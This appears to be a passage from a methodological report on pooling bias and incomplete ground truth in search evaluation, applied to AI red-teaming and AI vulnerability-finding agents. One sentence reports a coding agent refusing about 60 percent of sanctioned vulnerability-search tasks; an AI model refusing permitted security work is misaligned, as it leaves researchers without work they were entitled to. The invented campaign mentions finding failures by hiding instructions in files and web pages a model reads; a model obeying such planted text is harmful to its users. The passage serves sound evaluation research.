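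Benchmarks with only one or two known answers per query can have much larger gaps. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 25 search systems on 3,657 queries from older benchmarks, which listed 6,976 relevant passages. They found 29,824 more, using AI models as judges and people to settle the models' disagreements. Adding these passages changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems. Systems that rewrite a query before searching were most affected, as the new passages made up 21 to 22 percent of their top ten results.

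Ban and colleagues then added the 25 systems to the pool one by one, in random order. The number of new finds levelled off, and they concluded that they had effectively resolved the bias. But the curve covers only those 25 systems, and it would be just as flat if all of them ranked some kind of relevant passage below tenth place.

### Judging new results as systems arrive

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured how much unfairness results when a pool omits a whole family of systems. They took the top 100 results from 11 systems on four datasets and had GPT-4.1 judge them all. Then, for each of six families in turn, they counted documents as non-relevant if only that family had retrieved them.

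| Dataset | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Largest loss in score (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

The families' results overlapped most on Natural Questions, so leaving one out did little harm there.

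Their remedy is to judge whatever a new system adds and keep all the earlier judgements. This removed all 19 ranking errors, but that was guaranteed because the complete pool had defined the correct order. More impressively, the team compared 62 set-ups for a news search service over four weeks, and the 766,350 judgements cost about $800. At that price, there is little reason to count an unjudged result as wrong.

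However, the method covers only documents that at least one system has retrieved, so Nelson and colleagues go too far when they present it as a guarantee that no relevant document goes unassessed. A new system gets a fair score, but any relevant documents that every system missed remain unknown.

### What agreement between elicitation methods is worth

If several red teams keep reporting the same failure modes, there may be few others to find, or the teams may be searching in the same way. Methods that look varied can share a bias. The 50 AQUAINT runs used different algorithms and different amounts of human help, but nearly all favoured documents with the same title words. Red teams might similarly share a collection of published tricks, a language, or the habit of attacking a model only through its chat window.

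Using several AI models to search or judge does not guarantee variety either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

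Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the models share an error on 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, and on up to 5 percent if they are not. The same arithmetic applies to two searches, with p₁ and p₂ as the shares of items that each one misses. A positive ρ means that the searches are dependent, and that each is more likely to miss an item if the other missed it.

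Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity in two ways. With one, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared error only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. By the same reasoning, adding an elicitation method that is different from the first but weak may do little to reduce the number of items both methods miss.

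Evaluators could adapt the title-word measure to look for a shared bias. They might track whether the proportion of findings that start from an English chat prompt falls as the search goes on. If most findings still start that way when the budget runs out, the search may have ended before it reached the other kinds, as AQUAINT's pooling did.

In the invented campaign, suppose a third team learned its methods from team A. It reports 32 failure modes, and 30 of them are among the 58 that A and B had already found. This 94 percent overlap makes the combined list look nearly complete. A fourth team then hides instructions in files and web pages that the model reads, and reports 25 failure modes, only 4 of which were already known. Its list is the shortest of the four, but it raises the total from 60 to 81.

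The evaluator now knows that the first three teams had a blind spot, but not how many more failures are in it. If the fourth team had found nothing new, that would have been better evidence of completeness than the third team's overlap, provided the fourth team was good at its kind of attack.

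## Can scores be corrected for results that nobody judged?

When a system returns a document that no assessor has read, TREC counts it as non-relevant. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat, 2015) describes two alternatives, dropping the document from the list or reporting the range of scores it could lead to, and finds drawbacks in all three methods. Other researchers estimate the effect of the missing judgments from a random sample, or from how much earlier systems' scores fell under TREC's rule. Each correction relies on an assumption about the unjudged documents and can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

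### Dropping the unjudged documents

A condensed list is what remains of a ranked list after the evaluator removes every unjudged document. Its precision is

precision = relevant results ÷ (relevant results + judged non-relevant results)

Suppose a system's top ten contains 4 relevant documents, 3 non-relevant ones and 3 that nobody has judged. Precision is 40 percent if the unjudged documents count as non-relevant, and 4 out of 7, or 57 percent, if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them is equivalent to assuming that 57 percent of them are relevant. That share is probably too high, since no contributing system ranked these documents high enough to put them in the pool.

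In *Corpus Subsampling*, Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when researchers reuse a collection after judging has ended. They took the runs from nine TREC tasks on four collections, the largest with a billion documents. They left out one group's runs at a time, formed a pool from the top ten results of everyone else's runs, and scored the omitted runs against that pool. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that covers the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

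When Fröbe and colleagues counted unjudged documents as non-relevant, the left-out runs scored too low on every collection, by an average of 0.005 on MS MARCO and 0.072 on ClueWeb12. They also limited the runs to documents from the judged pool, which is almost the same as condensing the lists, and the scores were then too high by 0.005 to 0.031.

The table also compares each treatment's ordering of the systems with their order under complete judgements, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

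| Collection | Left-out systems against contributors, unjudged counted as non-relevant | Same, unjudged dropped | Left-out systems against each other, unjudged counted as non-relevant | Same, unjudged dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb09 | 0.930 | 0.832 | 0.565 | 0.586 |
| ClueWeb12 | 0.895 | 0.939 | 0.302 | 0.699 |
| MS MARCO | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Robust04 | 0.978 | 0.948 | 0.884 | 0.899 |

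Dropping the unjudged documents helped a great deal on ClueWeb12, which had few contributing runs, but on ClueWeb09 and Robust04 it made comparisons between new and contributing systems worse. A likely reason is that assessors have judged all of a contributing system's first ten results, so dropping unjudged documents doesn't change its score, while a new system's score then depends only on documents that other systems also found.

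Scoring a red team on a condensed list would give it neither credit nor blame for findings the reviewer couldn't assess, which may well be its most original ones.

### Bpref

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, designed a score that depends only on judged documents. They called it bpref, for binary preference, because it treats any relevant document as preferable to any non-relevant one and penalises a system for putting them in the wrong order:

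bpref = (1 ÷ R) × Σ (1 − n ÷ R)

R is the number of known relevant documents, and the sum covers the ones the system retrieved. For each of these, n is the number of documents judged non-relevant that the system ranked above it, capped at R.

Suppose assessors know of four relevant documents. A system returns, in order, a relevant document, an unjudged one, a non-relevant one, a relevant one, an unjudged one and a relevant one. It never finds the fourth relevant document. The first relevant document contributes 1. The other two it found each have one non-relevant document above them and contribute 0.75. Bpref is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625, and adding twenty more unjudged documents to the list wouldn't change it.

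To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted judgements from three TREC collections until only 1 percent remained, ranking the systems again at each stage. They regard two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's tau is above 0.9. Bpref's rankings stayed equivalent to the original until half the judgements were gone on the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were gone on TREC-8. Rankings by average precision, the usual score, deteriorated faster.

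Random deletion favors bpref, however, because it preserves a balance that a real pool may not have. The score is valid if, at any rank in a system's list, a relevant document is as likely to be in the pool as a non-relevant one. Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge that a good new system could retrieve documents for different reasons than the old ones did, and that more of its non-relevant documents might then be outside the pool. Bpref would ignore those errors. It would also give no credit for a kind of relevant document that other documents had crowded out of the pool, as happened with AQUAINT.

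### Inferred average precision

Bpref is meant for comparing systems, and its value isn't an estimate of any more familiar score. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, instead estimate average precision itself. To calculate average precision, an evaluator goes down the list and notes the precision so far at each relevant document, then averages these figures over all the known relevant documents, with zero for any that the system missed. Yilmaz and Aslam observed that this equals the average result of a random experiment:

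1. Pick a relevant document at random and note its rank, k. If the system did not retrieve it, the result is 0.
2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
3. Record 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

An evaluator can estimate the result even if assessors have judged only a random sample of the pool. Step 2 picks the relevant document itself with probability 1/k. Otherwise it picks one of the k − 1 documents above. Documents outside the pool count as non-relevant, and documents inside it count as relevant at the rate found in the sample:

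expected precision at rank k = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (d/(k − 1)) × (r/s)

Here d is the number of documents above rank k that are in the pool, s is how many of those the assessors judged, and r is how many they found relevant. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10, and six of the nine documents above it are in the pool. Assessors judged four of the six and found three relevant. The estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 6/9 × 3/4, or 0.55, which means about 5.5 of the first ten documents are probably relevant, including the one at rank 10. If s is zero, the formula divides by zero, so Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to the counts.

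On TREC-8 data, inferred average precision had a typical error of 0.019 with 30 percent of the judgements and 0.046 with 5 percent, compared with the average precision from all the judgements. The differences for bpref were 0.070 and 0.197, though the comparison is a little unfair because bpref was never meant to equal average precision. The two methods were much closer at ranking systems. With 5 percent of the judgements, tau was 0.84 for inferred average precision and 0.81 for bpref.

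Inferred average precision corrects for unjudged results inside the pool, but it treats everything outside the pool as non-relevant. It can therefore accurately estimate the score that judging the whole pool would give, yet repeat any error in that score caused by relevant results missing from the pool.

### Weighting a random sample

A random sample can also show roughly how many relevant documents remain among the unjudged results. If a document had probability π of entering the sample, each relevant document in the sample represents 1/π documents. Adding up these weights gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, named after two statisticians:

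estimated total = Σ (1/π), over the relevant documents in the sample

Suppose 1,000 results are unjudged, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being read by the assessor, who finds 3 relevant ones. Each represents ten, so the estimated total is 30. Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of such an estimate. When documents enter the sample independently, it reduces to

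variance = Σ (1/π² − 1/π)

For 3 finds at a sampling rate of 10 percent, the estimated variance is 3 × (100 − 10), or 270. The standard error is the square root of 270, about 16, which is more than half the estimate of 30. The usual shortcut of taking two standard errors on either side gives a range from about −3 to 63, but a count can't be negative. An exact calculation gives a 95 percent interval from 7 to 84. The assessor can be fairly confident that some relevant documents remain unread, but can't tell whether there are five or eighty.

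Reading more results would narrow this interval. If the assessor had read half the results and found 15 relevant ones, the estimate would again be 30, but the standard error would be only 5.5.

Sampling rates can vary with rank. Since most relevant documents are near the top of the rankings, an assessor might read half of the top results and one in twenty of the rest. If the assessor found two relevant documents near the top and one further down, the first two would count as 4 in total and the third as 20. The estimated total would be 24 with a standard error of about 20, and nearly all of that uncertainty would come from the document found further down.

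Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, worked out which sampling rates give the most precise scores. The best design for scoring one system samples each document with probability proportional to its contribution to the score. Nobody knows those contributions before judging, so evaluators have to approximate them. For comparing systems, the paper's designs generally needed at most half as many judgements as earlier sampling rules.

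After every few judgements, Li and Kanoulas adjust the sampling rates to favour systems that are doing well. They record each document's chance of selection so that the weights can allow for it. A document with a 2 percent chance on each of 50 draws has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent, chance of entering the sample at least once. If it is relevant, it counts as about 1.6 documents. Move-to-front pooling also favours productive systems, but it chooses documents by a rule, so evaluators have no selection probabilities with which to correct its results.

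Schnabel and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if it would be right on average over many samples, though the estimate from any one sample can be far off. Their proof requires every document that would affect the score to have some chance of selection. Giving more weight to the sampled documents can't reliably make up for a relevant document that had no chance of being selected.

### Learning the correction from other systems

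An evaluator who has only an old pool and a new system can apply the leave-out-uniques test to the runs that contributed to the pool, then raise the new system's score by the average amount those runs lose. Webber and Park (2009) object in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias* that this assumes the new system is similar to the old ones.

Correcting a score for the average loss can leave most of the error in place. On AQUAINT, this correction would have raised the score of Buckley's unusual run only from 0.202 to 0.209, far short of its full score of 0.266.

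Webber and Park's alternative is to have assessors fully judge all the systems, old and new, on a shared set of topics. The evaluator measures the new system's loss on those topics and uses it to adjust the system's scores on the old ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

adjusted score = score on the old topics + (full score − score from old pool) on the shared topics

Suppose a new system scores 0.40 on the shared topics when assessors judge all its results, but 0.34 when the results that only it found don't count. If it scores 0.31 on the old topics, adding the 0.06 difference gives an adjusted score of 0.37. In simulations with TREC data, Webber and Park found that even a fairly small number of shared topics greatly reduced the error, and more topics reduced it further.

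The correction no longer depends on the new system resembling the old ones, but it does require the shared topics to resemble the old topics. Individual topics may not resemble each other, because some have many more relevant documents than others. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (2017) therefore adjusts scores separately for each topic. A red team would have the same problem if it measured its missed findings on cybersecurity tasks and applied the correction to biology tasks.

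Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2015), in *Splitting Water*, estimate the correction from the effect of merging the new run with the pooled runs. They first calculate an indicator of whether a correction is needed, which helps to identify a good run that is very different from the runs used to build the pool. Their method reduced errors in scores and rankings on 15 TREC collections.

*The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* (2016) improved on such estimates by using a pattern in how likely runs are to add new relevant documents to a pool. Across runs, these probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, so most are small and a few are much larger. The correction for a new run starts from this distribution.

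Both methods correct precision. To correct recall, Lipani (2018), in *On Biases in Information retrieval models and evaluation*, returned to simulating the absence of pooled runs, so the recall correction is open to Webber and Park's objection. The design of the pool matters too. The earlier corrections for precision were made for fixed-depth pools. Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2016), in *The Curious Incidence of Bias Corrections in the Pool*, simulated other designs on 12 collections to advise organisers which to choose.

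Another option is to predict the missing judgements one by one. Büttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, used the existing judgements to generate the rest automatically. This was more accurate than bpref when the judged set was large but biased. But a program that learns only from documents in the pool may miss relevant documents unlike any in the pool.

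Researchers usually test these corrections by hiding some of the known judgements and checking how well the method recovers the original score. *The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool*, for example, measures success by closeness to the original pool. A correction can pass such a test perfectly and still miss what the original pool missed.

### Reporting a range

All the methods so far produce one number, which depends on a guess about the unjudged documents. Rank-biased precision, or RBP, can show how much difference the guess makes. It assumes a reader who looks at the first result and goes on from each result to the next with a fixed probability p. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, gives the formula as

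RBP = (1 − p) × Σ rᵢ × p^(i − 1)

where rᵢ is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The weights of all the ranks add up to 1. The residual is the total weight of the ranks whose documents nobody has judged. RBP on its own counts those documents as non-relevant, and adding the residual gives the score if all of them were relevant.

With p = 0.8, the first rank has a weight of 0.2, the second 0.16, the third 0.128, and so on. Suppose the documents at ranks 1, 2 and 8 are relevant, while those at ranks 5, 9 and 10 and everywhere below rank 10 are unjudged. The score is 0.40 and the residual is 0.25, so the true score lies between 0.40 and 0.65. A second system with a score of 0.50 and a residual of 0.05 lies between 0.50 and 0.55. The second system has the higher reported score, but the first may be better. Of the first system's unjudged documents, judging the one at rank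 5 would reduce the residual the most, by 0.08.

An evaluator who wants a single figure can assume that each unjudged document is relevant with probability q. The expected score is then the reported score plus q times the residual. With q = 0.2, the first system would get 0.45.

Park extended this to averages over many queries and derived a confidence interval. In an example with 50 queries, p = 0.8 and only the first ten results judged, setting q to 0.05 adds between 0.003 and 0.008 to the average score, with 95 percent confidence. Setting q to 0.5 adds between 0.049 and 0.059. These narrow intervals don't overlap. They allow for chance but not for a wrong value of q, so an evaluator who reports only one will seem far more certain than the data justify. The residual of about 0.107 is less precise, but it doesn't depend on q.

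The method works because RBP doesn't use the total number of relevant documents, whereas recall and scores such as average precision and nDCG do. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, point out that a residual is hard to calculate for these scores, because one more relevant document can raise a system's score if the system found it and lower the score if it didn't. They recommend reporting a score like RBP alongside any recall-based one, as a warning of imprecise results. That warning is useful to someone who wants to know recall, but it doesn't supply the total number of relevant documents.

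### Unchecked outputs from AI models

AI evaluators also collect more outputs than they can check. A red team may save thousands of a model's responses but have time to review only a few hundred, in which case it can sample the rest. Other outputs are hard to assess. For example, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a laboratory procedure would work without carrying it out. In such cases, reporting a range of possible scores is more honest than guessing.

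In the invented campaign, suppose the logs of teams A and B contain 1,000 unchecked outputs. A reviewer examines a random tenth of them and finds 3 real failures, each of a kind that isn't among the 58 already known. The estimate for all 1,000 is about 30 such outputs, with the same wide interval as before, but there may be fewer than 30 new failure modes because several outputs can show the same one. A failure mode that occurs in ten outputs has a 65 percent chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 10 percent for one that occurs once.

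The reviewer can search the logs for more examples of the three kinds and weight each kind by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. The estimate is 4.6 new failure modes if each kind occurs in ten outputs, and 30 if each occurs in one.

Suppose instead that there is nothing else to find in the logs, but team A has 10 further findings that the reviewer can't confirm or reject. Any that are real are distinct failure modes that B didn't find. The pool then contains between 58 and 68 failure modes, of which A found between 40 and 50. A's relative recall ranges from 69 percent if none of the 10 are real to 74 percent if all are. B's ranges from 52 percent down to 44 percent, so its score depends on how the reviewer settles A's findings.

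These ranges cover only what the teams produced. TREC organisers have a list of every document, so they could in principle draw a random sample from the whole collection. This would usually be a poor use of assessors' time because relevant documents are so rare, as the STAIRS researchers discovered, but every document would have a chance of selection. Red teams have no list of a model's failure modes to sample from, and there are far too many possible prompts for a random sample of them to help much.

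A failure mode that no team triggers doesn't appear in the logs, so it can't be sampled or contribute to a residual. If the first three teams in the campaign never triggered the 21 failure modes that the fourth team added, a reviewer could have checked every output from those three teams without finding any of them.

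## What happens when the finds of several AI systems are pooled?

An evaluator can merge the findings of several red teams or AI agents, check each one, and score every contributor against the merged list, as TREC does with the results of several search systems. The parts correspond as follows.

| Information retrieval | Capability elicitation | Vulnerability search |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Behaviour of the model | Possible flaw in a program |
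| Topic | Threat model and scoring rule | Kinds of flaw in scope |
| Ranked run | Findings from one elicitation method | Reports from one agent |
| Assessor | Verifier | Reviewer, or a program that tests each report |
| Pool | Merged findings | Merged reports, without duplicates |

Software vulnerabilities are a good test case because a verifier can confirm each one, but nobody knows how many a large program contains. The program stands in for the model under test, and the AI agents searching it stand in for the red teams.

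*Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018) similarly compared vulnerability search to the search for legal evidence and medical studies, where people want nearly all the relevant items but can inspect only a few candidates. The relevant items were source files with at least one vulnerability. A program has a fixed number of files, and a reviewer with enough time could read them all, so the comparison with documents was nearly exact.

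The comparison with document search is looser for a model's behaviour. A document collection is finite and stays the same while people search it, whereas a model's possible outputs are practically unlimited and its developer may change the model between tests. Organisers can use identification numbers to remove duplicate documents automatically, but someone has to decide whether two teams' descriptions of a failure mode describe the same one. TREC's assessors read only the top of each ranked run, but a red team may hand in its findings in no particular order, so a reviewer who can't check everything doesn't know where to start.

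### From reports to confirmed finds

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI models searched the core of the Windows operating system, with no list of answers to score them against, and submitted 334 reports. An automated judge rejected 58 of these, mostly because a file was missing, the test program did not build or no crash occurred. Another 28 were valid but duplicated other reports, which left 248 distinct findings. The judge ran each test program four times, and requiring a crash every time would have reduced the count to 189.

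Some findings are explanations in prose, so they can't be checked by running them. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a study of flaws in web applications, used an AI model to decide whether each finding matched a known flaw. The model wasn't told which tool had produced the finding, just as TREC's assessors aren't told which system ranked a document highly. A security researcher repeated 85 of the decisions and agreed with the model on 81.

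The rule for what counts as a match can greatly change the results. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) points out that one bug may have several locations and belong to several types. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested security tools on 20 web applications with 108 listed vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex Security, running its GPT-5.6 Sol model, found 80 of them when a match required only the right file, but only 34 when it required a location within two lines of the listed one. The tool often pointed to a line just above the dangerous one.

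### The Revelio study

Revelio is a system for finding memory-safety vulnerabilities, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. A cheap AI model reads the code and lists possible vulnerabilities, and a stronger model tries to write an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. The verifier is a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, and Revelio reports only the vulnerabilities that the sanitizer confirms.

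In *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the system of the same name with three general coding agents on 100 codebases, each with one known vulnerability. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| Agent | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmed | Known ones found (of 100) | Others found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 175 | 69 | 106 |
| Claude Code | 107 | 55 | 53 | 2 |
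| Codex | 97 | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Sorcar | 43 | 31 | 31 | 0 |

Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities, including 122 that all three other agents missed. A pool of those three agents' results would have contained at most 86 vulnerabilities.

These counts also bound the size of the full pool. Revelio shared 53 finds with the other agents, and Claude Code alone found 55, so the others must have found at least 2 that Revelio missed. They can't have found more than 33 that it missed, made up of 31 known vulnerabilities and 2 others from Claude Code. The pool holds between 177 and 208 vulnerabilities, which puts Revelio's relative recall between 84 and 99 percent, but its recall of the known vulnerabilities was only 69 percent. Relative recall overstates Revelio's coverage because Revelio supplied most of the pool.

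Revelio found 1.3 times as many known vulnerabilities as Claude Code, but 3.2 times as many in total. The share of known vulnerabilities found can be calculated because their total number is known. No one knows how many other vulnerabilities there are, so the 106 found could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Hou and colleagues infer that Revelio can find more than two-thirds of all the memory-safety vulnerabilities in the benchmark. That goes beyond the evidence, because someone had already found the known vulnerabilities, and the rest may be harder to find.

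To save money, the researchers told every agent which file contained the known vulnerability. This made the task easier, so the results don't show how well the agents would search a whole codebase. The researchers asked the general agents to find every memory error, but the agents made about one claim per codebase or fewer. They may have stopped early, in which case part of the gap reflects how long they searched. Claude Code also refused about 60 percent of tasks with its newer model, and the researchers used an older model where the newer one failed.

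Revelio ranks suspected vulnerabilities before testing them, so the number it tests is something like a pool depth. On ten codebases, it found 6 vulnerabilities when it tested only the top-ranked one, 17 when it tested five, and 16 when it tested ten. A deeper TREC pool includes everything in a shallower one, so it can never contain fewer relevant documents. But an agent may search differently each time it runs, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee that it will find more vulnerabilities.

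In a separate test, Revelio searched seven projects that automated tools had been testing with generated inputs for five to eight years. For about $300, it found 19 previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities that those tools had missed. But Revelio's own pool leaves out logic flaws that cause no memory error, because they don't set off the sanitizer.

### What eight models missed together

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the Revelio pool missed. To measure that, researchers need a list of vulnerabilities that does not depend on the agents' finds. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 past code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability people later discovered. They gave the changes to eight AI models and credited a model only if it explained the cause of the flaw.

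The eight models' recall ranged from 32.5 to 78.1 percent. The best four together found 241 of the 265 vulnerabilities, and adding the other four raised the total only to 242. The pool still lacked 23 vulnerabilities, though an evaluator who saw it level off might have concluded that it was complete. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number of vulnerabilities missed by all eight, found by multiplying their miss rates, would have been only 0.05. Evidently, some vulnerabilities are hard for every model, or the models share blind spots.

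Yang and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models, in a different harness (scaffold). It completed the task on 22 of the missing vulnerabilities and found 6 of them. Changing the elicitation method for a model already in the pool therefore added more finds than adding four models had. The new method cost about ten times as much, and each report with one of these finds contained more than a dozen findings to check. Another specialised harness lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

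Shared instructions can also cause several systems to miss the same flaws. Tal and colleagues tested three set-ups of Claude Code's security review, whose built-in prompt excludes one kind of flaw and discourages reports of two others. None of the three set-ups reported any flaws of the excluded kind, but because of the prompt, their agreement was not evidence that such flaws were absent. With a different prompt, the same Claude model found 16 of the 20 listed vulnerabilities of these three kinds, up from 9.

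AI systems also resemble one another more than they resemble people. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,457 ordinary bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. The researchers had ten AI models search the code as it stood before the fixes. Two of the models found less than 1 percent of the bugs when asked to examine a whole project at once, so the researchers divided the code into small groups of files. The best set-up still found just 20.8 percent.

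All the models found similar types of bug. Mistakes in arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 percent of their findings but 9.9 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle a kind of input the code should support made up 7.7 percent of the models' findings and 18 percent of the fixes. The maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular computing environment or when a person looks at the output. The models mostly read code, so pooling findings from more of them may do little to uncover such bugs.

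Adding people's finds to the pool should help, as manual runs did at TREC. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were good at systematic searching but struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. A pool of finds from agents alone would probably contain few flaws that require a graphical interface to find.

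### Merging repeated runs

An agent may find different things each time it runs, so an evaluator can also pool several runs of the same agent. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tested this for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Most of the authors work for Ethiack, a security company. The researchers ran each agent three times on three web applications with 108 listed vulnerabilities, and the agents kept no memory of earlier runs.

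Some findings were duplicates or vague, so before scoring, an AI model identified every listed vulnerability that each finding might describe. An algorithm then paired findings with vulnerabilities to credit as many vulnerabilities as possible, using each finding and each vulnerability only once. Reporting the same vulnerability three times therefore earned credit once.

Merging three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its precision stayed comparatively high. Other set-ups gained less. PentAGI, running the same model, lost so much precision that on two of the three applications its merged results scored worse than its average run on a measure combining precision and recall.

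Merging can reduce precision because different runs often make the same real finds but different mistakes. Suppose each of three runs reports 10 real vulnerabilities and 2 false ones. If only 14 of the real finds are distinct but all 6 false ones are, precision falls from 83 percent for each run to 70 percent for the merged list. The reviewer has 20 reports to check instead of 12, and 4 of the 8 extra ones are wrong.

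Paina and colleagues ran one of their models, Muse Spark 1.3, five times. A single run found 15.9 percent of the listed bugs on average, and the five together found 26.7 percent. The five runs cost about $820 in total. The best single run of any model cost $1,185 and found 20.8 percent.

But repeated runs of one model are not independent searches. Other models found a listed bug 87 percent of the time when all nine runs of the model GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, but only 5 percent of the time when none had. Rerunning a model is a cheap way to collect more of the bugs it can find, but if it misses a bug in nine attempts, other models will probably miss it too.

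### When the reference list is incomplete

Studies that score agents against a list of known flaws usually count any other finding as wrong, just as TREC counts unjudged documents as not relevant. Some of those findings may be real, so measured precision is a lower bound on true precision, provided the listed flaws are real.

The difference can be large. In the main comparison by Paina and colleagues, none of the ten models had a measured precision above 8.1 percent, yet a panel of AI judges confirmed 84 percent of a sample of the findings that weren't on the list. The researchers estimate that a tool that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26 to 47 percent, because the list covers 18 months of fixes. The list also had errors, and the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

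Tal and colleagues found the same problem in their own benchmark. They all work for Snyk, and one of the tools they tested was the company's own Snyk Code, which analyses code by fixed rules instead of using a language model. Snyk Code reported 425 findings, of which 89 matched the list, so its measured precision was 20.9 percent. Most of the other findings were of kinds that the list didn't cover.

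The researchers also reviewed 15 groups of unlisted findings that several AI set-ups had reported and Snyk Code had not. They judged 13 to be real. At least seven were new vulnerabilities of kinds that the list was supposed to cover, and the researchers reproduced those seven in the running applications. There may be more, because they did not review findings that only one set-up had reported.

Adding missing vulnerabilities to a list can only raise a tool's measured precision, but it can move recall either way. If a tool found *m* of the N listed vulnerabilities, and *v* of *u* newly added ones, its recall changes from

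*m*/N to (*m* + *v*)/(N + *u*)

which is an increase only if the tool found a larger share of the new ones than of the old ones. Snyk Code found 89 of 108, or 82 percent. With the seven new vulnerabilities on the list, it would have found 89 of 115, or 77 percent. That would be an unfair comparison, however, since the researchers had selected findings that Snyk Code did not report. They left the seven out of the main results.

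Snyk Code came first in those results, four vulnerabilities ahead of Claude Code, but Tal and colleagues say the gap could easily be chance. The order also depended on elicitation. In a later run on 19 of the applications, Claude Code without its restrictive review prompt found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, and Snyk Code found 87. The vendor deserves credit for publishing this, but its employees also wrote the list, which they acknowledge could have biased the comparison in either direction.

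Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings, add the real ones to the list and rescore every agent. Public vulnerability databases also keep changing, so Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) treat the list in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* as a snapshot from a particular time. Scores from different versions of a list aren't comparable unless someone recalculates them against the same version.

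Suppose the invented campaign has a published list of 25 failure modes. Team A found 15 of them and team B found 10, including 5 that A also found. The reviewer confirmed all 40 of A's findings, but A's precision measured against the list is 15 out of 40, or 38 percent. The teams' recall depends on whose unlisted findings are added to the list.

| Reference list | Failure modes on the list | A's recall | B's recall |
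|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 25 | 60% | 40% |
| With A's other findings added | 50 | 80% | 34% |
| With both teams' other findings added | 63 | 63% | 48% |

If the evaluator adds only A's findings to the list, A appears more than twice as good as B. Adding both teams' findings removes that advantage. But even the longest list leaves out the 21 failure modes that the fourth team found by hiding instructions in files and web pages, except any that were already among the published 25.

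## What can the overlap between two searches reveal about what both missed?

A pool contains only what somebody found. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many other items exist. Biologists developed it to count wild animals, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. Suppose a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, and 6 of them have bands. The 41 banded frogs are therefore probably about 6/62 of the pond's population, which gives an estimate of 424 frogs.

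Two red teams can take the place of the two catches. In the invented campaign, team A found 40 failure modes, team B found 30, and 12 were on both lists. B therefore found 12 of A's 40, or 30 percent. If B was equally good at finding all the others, it found 30 percent of everything. Its list has 30 failure modes, so the total is 100. In general,

N = M × n ÷ m

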